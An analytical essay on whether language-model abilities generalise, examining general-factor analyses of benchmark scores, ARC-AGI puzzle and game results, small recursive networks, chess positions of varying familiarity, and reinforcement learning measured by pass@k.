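These experiments also separate the number of rules from how widely they are spread. Networks trained on few rules memorised them. Those trained on many similar rules learned to handle new ones of the same sort, but only those trained on many widely spread rules learned to handle the whole space. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that researchers use "diversity" both for the number of tasks of one type and for the number of types. The objection concerns the number of types, which the regression experiments kept at one.

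*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. It shows that a model's in-context performance on any task is mathematically tied to the set of tasks in its training. More varied data can therefore widen the range of things a model can learn from its prompt, but the model still depends on that data.

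How wide the range can become is still unclear. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model trained on short programs produced through self-play. The model learned from examples in its prompt to look up items in a list, reverse strings, and find sums and maximums, and it did so more broadly than a model trained on a fixed set of artificial data. These tasks are much more varied than one family of equations, but a short program can perform each of them, so they may still belong to the kinds of problem that the training covered.

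## The general factor in models' test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. Researchers have since applied his method to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. The results bear on premise 2 because its distinction matters less in practice if scores on knowledge and reasoning always rise together.

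### Extracting a factor from three tests

Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 if they have no such relation. In this example the correlations are:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.56
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.48
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.42

In factor analysis, a researcher looks for one unobserved quantity that could account for all three figures. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with that quantity. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. The loading of vocabulary is therefore

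√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8

and the same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives back the original correlations.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of 50%. In real batteries of human tests, the average is usually 40 to 50%.

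Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. This total also includes variation specific to each test, including measurement error, so the percentage is higher. For the three tests above, it is 66% instead of 50%.

### Why the factor need not be a cause

A general factor summarises the correlations between test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it. Many psychologists accept the pattern but reject this explanation.

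In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative, in which each test draws on a sample of many small, separate abilities. If there were 100 of these, all independent and equally important, and each test used a random 70, two tests would share about 49, and their scores would have a correlation of about 49/70, or 0.7. A strong general factor would appear even though none of the abilities is general.

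A sceptic can say the same about language models. If training data supplies hundreds of small skills and every test draws on many of them, then models with more data will do better on every test. A general factor would then appear in their scores even if only Premise 1 were true.

### A dominant factor among language models

The best-known study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In March 2024, they downloaded scores from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Many of the 3,862 entries were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 for the main analysis. They chose 12 tests and expected them to fall into four groups that psychologists use to classify human abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

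All the correlations between models' test scores were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Some of the difference from people is due to measurement, because people get tired and lose concentration, while a model can answer thousands of questions without doing so. But even on the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

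The tests did not fall into the four expected groups. The planned analysis produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The tests of "fluid reasoning" had little in common. In one of them, HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading test, but at only 0.45 with scores on elementary mathematics, another supposed test of fluid reasoning.

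*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor with newer models and harder tests. It analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard public tests), including graduate-level science, programming and competition mathematics. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

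### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac were unsure what their factor measured. They called it "artificial general ability" because "artificial general intelligence" would have assumed that it measured intelligence. In earlier work, Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued that an intelligence test must include new tasks, and that language models' results might be better evidence of achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, than of intelligence.

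The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar objection in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed giving computers new IQ tests, written by experts on human intelligence, at two levels of difficulty. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms for the tests afterwards, much as they had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Detterman would have counted only success at the second level as intelligence.

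Ilić and Gignac say modern models partly meet that condition, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmark questions. But none of the 12 tests was a good measure of fluid reasoning, and several were school or professional exams, so a factor extracted from them could reflect either general intelligence or a good general education.

### How much of the factor is model size

Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.54 between 577 models' scores on the general factor and their number of parameters. Those scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, while scores on the smaller factor for knowledge and reading stopped improving at 15 to 20 billion.

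These results do not show what more data would do, because Ilić and Gignac had training-data figures for too few of the models. The diminishing returns may come partly from a shortage of data. Judging by the Chinchilla experiments, gains would be weaker if developers had enlarged their models without adding text in proportion.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis examines the construct validity of benchmarks, which is psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. For example, two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography test. If all the correlations are equally high, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

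Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared (a different measure from the percentages above), and model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and the S-shaped curve along which scores typically rise from chance level towards a perfect score. In this version no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the single factor had been illusory.

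The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the factor split almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have caused the split. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as in human tests.

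It is also unclear what it would mean for the factor to be a stand-in for size. If bigger networks are more intelligent, removing the effect of size also removes some of the intelligence. Factor analysis cannot distinguish this from a case in which bigger networks simply have more separate skills.

### Models that improve at everything together

Release dates create a similar problem. Suppose practice at translation, chess or programming does nothing for the other two skills, but developers add training material for all three every year. The first year's model scores 20, 30 and 25 on the three tests, the next year's 40, 50 and 45, and the third year's 60, 70 and 65. The correlation between every pair of tests is exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the variance.

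Krakauer estimated how much release date matters, using the scores of 19 well-known models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores. It still accounted for 77% when Krakauer measured each score relative to the one expected for the model's release date, so improvement over time does not fully explain the general factor.

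Removing the trend does not make the models independent, though. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and know which benchmarks others will use to judge them. A company with more money than its rivals can prepare its models for all of those benchmarks, which would raise their scores on every one whether or not the models had a general ability.

Krakauer's main claim is that the factor has weakened since developers stopped relying so heavily on scale. To show this, Krakauer divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the four tests with the most complete results:

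| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the peak period, companies were mostly training larger versions of similar models on more data. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Krakauer suggests a second dimension then emerged, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that mainly recall a wide range of material.

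Four models are far too few to establish this. Krakauer also shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which destroys any real connection between the tests. The first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. No second factor passed the statistical test in any period with enough models to analyse. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

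The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models, but the periods' different lengths may explain part of it. Krakauer treats progress within each period as negligible, even though scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 percentage points a year and the peak period lasted about a year, twice as long as the next one. Models had more time to improve across all the tests during the longer period, which would have strengthened the correlations between their scores.

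Krakauer also reports trade-offs between skills once the general factor is removed, but arithmetic alone would produce roughly the same result. In the leftover scores on five tests, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The five tests had almost equal weight in the general component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, like deviations from an average. Five such numbers have an average correlation of about −0.25, even if improving at one skill never makes a model worse at another.

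### What a higher factor score shows

The factor's strength, such as 92%, measures how closely the scores move together, not how high they are. If every model gained ten points on every test, the percentage would not change. Between Krakauer's peak period and the next, the average score rose from 59% to 80% while the factor weakened.

A model's score on the factor rises when it does better on the tests, and Krakauer found that these scores increased steadily with release date. The increase is good evidence of broader competence but much weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the score does not account for how much practice a model needed.

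To find out whether a general ability grows with data, researchers have to vary the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment with added Python code came closer to answering this. It showed that training on one kind of material helped with another, which correlations between finished models' test scores cannot show.

### Weaknesses that the factor can hide

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that their ten benchmarks were measuring much the same thing, so they adapted three tests of basic abilities that psychologists use with patients and healthy people:

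- In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell.
- In a spatial working memory task, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
- In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning.

They gave these tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven people took the memory and card tests, and nine took a text version of the matrices. The models' average score across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the new tests mostly measured the general factor.

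Scores on Raven's matrices in picture form had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although with ten models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The best model solved 49% of the picture puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study. When the grids contained strings of characters instead, GPT-5 chose the right answer 54% of the time and people only 43%. The two versions used different puzzles, but such a large reversal suggests that the models had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them.

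Performance was also unreliable. In the easier memory task with pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three runs with the same set-up, with a standard deviation of 0.38. People averaged 0.96, although they, unlike the models, had no record of their earlier moves. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 from pictures with a text description.

In more recent tests, vision also causes many of the failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts at questions that require intuitive visual judgement. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture does not show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause.

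Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all models share, because it uses only the differences between them. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, eight models all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three attempts. Those questions contribute nothing to any correlation, because every model has the same score on them. Factor analysis would also miss a limit that the transformer architecture imposed on every model in the sample, so a strong general factor is not evidence against premise 3.

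Good overall scores also do not guarantee steady progress on each ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but did worse than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

Visual weakness is not universal, however. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out how objects are arranged after something in a scene moves. GPT-6 Astra answered 94% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87% for people. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects were near another, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different selections of questions. The models had no component designed for three-dimensional geometry, but the study could not determine whether size, data or something else explained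 their success.

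## Scores on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

On most tests, a model can score well because its training data contained many similar questions. In 2019, Chollet published a set of puzzles he hoped would remove this advantage. Nobody can practise a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere else, so the score should depend on the test-taker's ability to learn, which Chollet calls intelligence. The series, ARC-AGI, now has three versions. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, runs it.

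### One puzzle and one game

Suppose a puzzle shows three examples, each with a "before" grid and an "after" grid. In the first, the "before" grid contains a hollow blue square and a single red cell. In the "after" grid, red fills the square and the red cell outside it is gone. In the second, yellow fills a green rectangle in the same way. The third has two hollow shapes, and only the larger one is filled. The test-taker then gets a new grid with four hollow shapes and a purple cell, and has to produce its "after" grid.

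According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles use grids of up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with cells in ten colours. The test-taker has two attempts and must get every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule and assumes only "core knowledge" that children typically acquire before age four, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside. Two people who tried the private puzzles from the first version of the test scored 97% and 98%.

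ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games that have no instructions.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several of these puzzles. In the game cd82, the player controls a container and must copy a target pattern shown in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The container's orientation determines which side gets the paint. The player has to discover all of this by pressing keys and watching what happens. A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

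The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scoring rule. The score for a level is

(h/a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. For example, suppose a model matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

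Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning, but it does not measure how much computation the player uses.

According to ARC Prize, people can solve 100% of the games, but only as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would probably fail some of the games.

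### Seven years of scores

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to figures from Chollet that Willison quotes. Over those four years, developers enormously increased model size and the amount of training text. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 was a reasoning model that used a long chain of thought. OpenAI had also trained it on the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

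Up to 2024, more data and bigger networks brought large gains on exams but almost none on these puzzles, which is some of the best evidence the sceptics have. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on the first version of the puzzles when they could not reason before answering. But the later rise in scores is a problem for premise 3, because a chain of thought does not require a new architecture. The scores also don't show that pretraining was useless, since reasoning models start from a pretrained network, and o3's extra training might not have worked on one as weak as GPT-3.

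o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that made it refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

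Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model's only memory of earlier moves is the notes it keeps. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
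| By September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a score of 7.8% was both scandalously good and scandalously bad, because it was about 20 times GPT-5.5's score but far below what people achieve. He thought that if the trend continued, models would come close to the maximum by the end of the year, and they did so in two months.

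When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After the GPT-6 Astra result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported. However, ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of the real world does not.

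### How the models played

In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In a paint game, Opus identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 treated the same game as a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle, and mistook another game for Breakout.

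Finishing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of a game. In a game that involves pushing shapes into matching outlines, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite its mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level was easy enough for this not to matter, but Opus kept the theory on the second level and never recovered. These failures fit the sceptics' view well, because the models relied on familiar games and learned little from the new one.

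GPT-6 Astra did much better. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. In a game with extendable arms, it invented a shorthand for the state of the screen and the available actions. One note, "rotate=(49,18)", gave the column and row of the button for rotating. Another listed, in order, which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten and by how much. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols, and check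 its predictions against what happened.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called these symbolic models "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had campaigned for such an approach for nearly a decade. Astra seems to benefit from explicit symbols and rules, but this isn't evidence of a new architecture, because an ordinary transformer can write symbols and read them back. Marcus thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks.

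Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but it cost more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt, before small bonuses. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can compare many plans before it makes a move.

### What changed between the models

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, with the same parameters and architecture. The 37-point difference comes from the surrounding software and from settings such as how much the model reasons. This might be better described as removing a handicap than as a gain in intelligence, since a person who could remember only a few notes between moves would also play badly. ARC Prize still reports the standard score, partly because it believes an AGI should be able to cope with those conditions.

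Better software cannot explain all of the progress since July. According to a comment by the forum user intenex, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 30% in the adapted setup. If that is right, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score by about 55 points in the standard setup and 70 in the adapted one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference that combines the effects of the model and the software.

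Reasoning effort affected Astra's score much more in the standard setup than in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it was 96.7% with reasoning switched off and 98.6% at the maximum. However, with reasoning off in the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. This may be because Astra then did more of its working in its visible replies, which the standard setup keeps, whereas it discards hidden reasoning after each move.

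It is unclear what made Astra a better model than Sol. OpenAI's announcement mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but does not give Astra's size, architecture or amount of training data. The gain could have come from more data, reinforcement learning, a change to the network or all three. Astra would be strong evidence against premise 3 if OpenAI had kept the same architecture, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

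Special-purpose software can raise scores without making a model better at new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software that researchers at Duke University built around Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize therefore excludes software written for the games from its official ranking. OpenAI says the two settings it changed for Astra do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and preserving a model's reasoning is useful for many other tasks.

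### Training on similar puzzles

The most serious objection to all these scores is that developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. A developer could do this without the secret test questions by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this could produce millions of examples, enough that a supposedly new puzzle would usually resemble one the model had already seen.

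Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. In the puzzle files, numbers stand for colours. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the test or its colour codes. The model must have been trained on ARC material, but they could not say how much this helped it.

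Scores fell with each new version, which suggests that the older results overstated the models' general ability. The model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 but scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which had the same format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The new versions were also harder and tested additional abilities, so training on similar puzzles may not explain the whole drop.

ARC Prize designed the third version to make this kind of preparation less useful. It released only 25 of the 135 games, made the private ones harder and gave them mostly different rules. It also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

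These precautions make it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions. They do not rule out training on thousands of other small games that came without instructions, which would have taught it to explore, guess the goal and keep good notes. Under Chollet's definition, such practice is part of a player's experience and should count against the player. But most of the human testers had presumably played video games too, and nobody adjusted their scores for that. For premise 1, it matters little whether a model learned how to learn from many games or had the ability from the start. If practice on some games made Astra better at working out quite different ones, the premise is wrong.

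The speed of the improvement is hard to interpret for the same reason. AI models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 but only about six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3. The models may have become much better at learning, or developers may have become quicker at preparing them for new kinds of test. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI reasoning worked well only where a model already had enough knowledge of the field and could check its answers. Astra's success on games that require almost no outside knowledge is evidence against the first condition, unless its training included many similar games.

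### A direct test of architecture

Companies disclose too little about their commercial models for a clean test of architecture, but some much smaller networks are open to inspection. In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They reported that it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 27 million parameters. The design, which they said was inspired by the brain, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds each answer back into the network for revision until a learned signal stops the loop.

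ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on those from the second. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on the public puzzles. The two did equally well when each had only one attempt, with no revision. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of its small advantage.

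The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than one trained with a single pass.

The 15-point gain must come from better parameters, because the network makes its first attempt in one pass, without using the outer loop. This holds even if the loop is counted as a feature of the architecture, as it is in other looped networks. The architecture that attracted all the attention added little to the score compared with the way the researchers trained the network.

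The analysis also found that the network learned little from one puzzle that helped it with others. Sapient had trained it on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the evaluation. When ARC Prize trained it on the examples from only those 400, the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the network's ability therefore came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, where it worked out each rule by adjusting its parameters. This training was fair, because every test-taker sees those examples and the network never saw the final answers.

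Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the design to a single network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public version that scored 40% by answering 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with shapes turned or colours swapped, and choosing the most common answer. With one attempt at each original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. It also reached about 94% of its final accuracy after the first of its four rounds of revision, so the later rounds added little once training was over.

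When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the model the wrong identification number for each puzzle, its score fell to 0%. The model receives only a grid and an identification number when it answers, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. Without the correct number it cannot determine the rule, and a person who could not see the puzzle's examples would fail too. The model's limitation is that it cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples. Roye-Azar and colleagues studied only one version of the Tiny Recursive Model, and another might benefit more from revising its answers.

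An even smaller network, CompressARC, suggests that being able to adapt matters more than knowledge on these puzzles. It has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. GPT-4o, which was trained on a vast amount of text, scored 5%, although on a different set of puzzles.

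None of these small networks did well on ARC-AGI-2, where CompressARC scored 4%. Large reasoning models now score over 90%. This gap suggests that adapting to each puzzle works much better in a model that has already learned a great deal, but the large models differ from the small networks in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training data.

### Chess positions at three distances from the familiar

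ARC Prize can make its games unlike anything it knows of, but it cannot measure how far they are from a company's training data. Chess makes a rough estimate possible, because large databases show which positions people have played and written about. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds:

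- positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions after ten random moves by each side that do not occur in the database
- positions with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares

A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The first two rows below compare successive GPT models with little or no reasoning, and the last compares GPT-5 with itself. Each figure is the reduction in average loss.

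| Change | Well-known positions | Random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 70% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-5, minimal to moderate reasoning | 77% | 85% | 65% |

The first two rows resemble the early history of ARC-AGI-1. New generations became much better at familiar positions but barely improved at strange ones. This fits the sceptics' argument, although the generations differed in much more than the amount of training data. The last row resembles the arrival of o3, because letting GPT-5 reason for longer on random pieces helped far more than the two changes of generation together, which reduced the loss by only about 14%.

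Pleiss and colleagues see less benefit from reasoning. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 299 points per move in positions with random pieces, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, compared with 12 in well-known positions. They calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in well-known positions but by only 3.8% in random ones. They infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

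The calculation does not support that inference very well. It divides the total percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens used, and GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random-piece position. Since a loss cannot fall by more than 100%, even perfect play would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. The figure is low mostly because GPT-5 thought for longer about strange positions, as a person probably would.

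Strange positions may also be harder in themselves. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of 4 points per move in one kind of position and 54 in another. Some of that difference could come from unfamiliarity, since random arrangements are rare in its own games too. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

Pleiss and colleagues place more weight on illegal moves, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. With as little reasoning as possible, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known positions and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72%. This is good evidence that the models' grasp of the rules depended on familiar patterns, at least when they did little reasoning. It is not conclusive, because random positions may have fewer legal moves, and Pleiss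 and colleagues suggest matching positions for this in future. The newest model they tested was Opus 4.6, which also scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so later models may do considerably better.

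## Reinforcement learning on an unchanged architecture

The reasoning models that did much better on unfamiliar puzzles and chess positions had gone through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This stage leaves the architecture unchanged, so any new ability a model gains from it counts against premise 3. Researchers disagree about whether models gain new abilities this way or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

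### One round of training

Suppose a model has to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The correct answer, 1, is stored with the problem. The model writes eight solutions, and two of them give 1 as the final answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a bad argument that happens to reach 1 gets the full reward. For programming problems, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests.

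A common learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Here the average is 0.25, so the two correct solutions are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions a little more probable and those in the others a little less probable, in proportion to these differences. The adjusted model attempts more problems, and the process repeats.

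If all eight attempts fail, none of them is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all eight attempts in 85% of rounds. A model that never solves it can improve only by practicing other problems.

Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that the model can explore different lines of reasoning instead of following a single worked answer. In effect, the model generates its own training data and the checker selects from it. STaR, a 2022 method that *SmolTulu* (2024) credits with pioneering the approach, did this literally. It kept the model's solutions that reached the right answer and trained the model on them as ordinary text. Newer algorithms also learn from incorrect solutions.

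The model receives only a pass or fail from each check, so it can learn little about the world this way. Gains from this training are therefore hard to explain as added knowledge, though they could still be practised skill.

### One attempt or 256

The best-known case against new ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving the problem each time, then

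pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but over 256 independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%.

A model that scores higher than another with one attempt per problem can therefore score lower when both get many attempts. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 48%, but the share of problems it is expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 80%.

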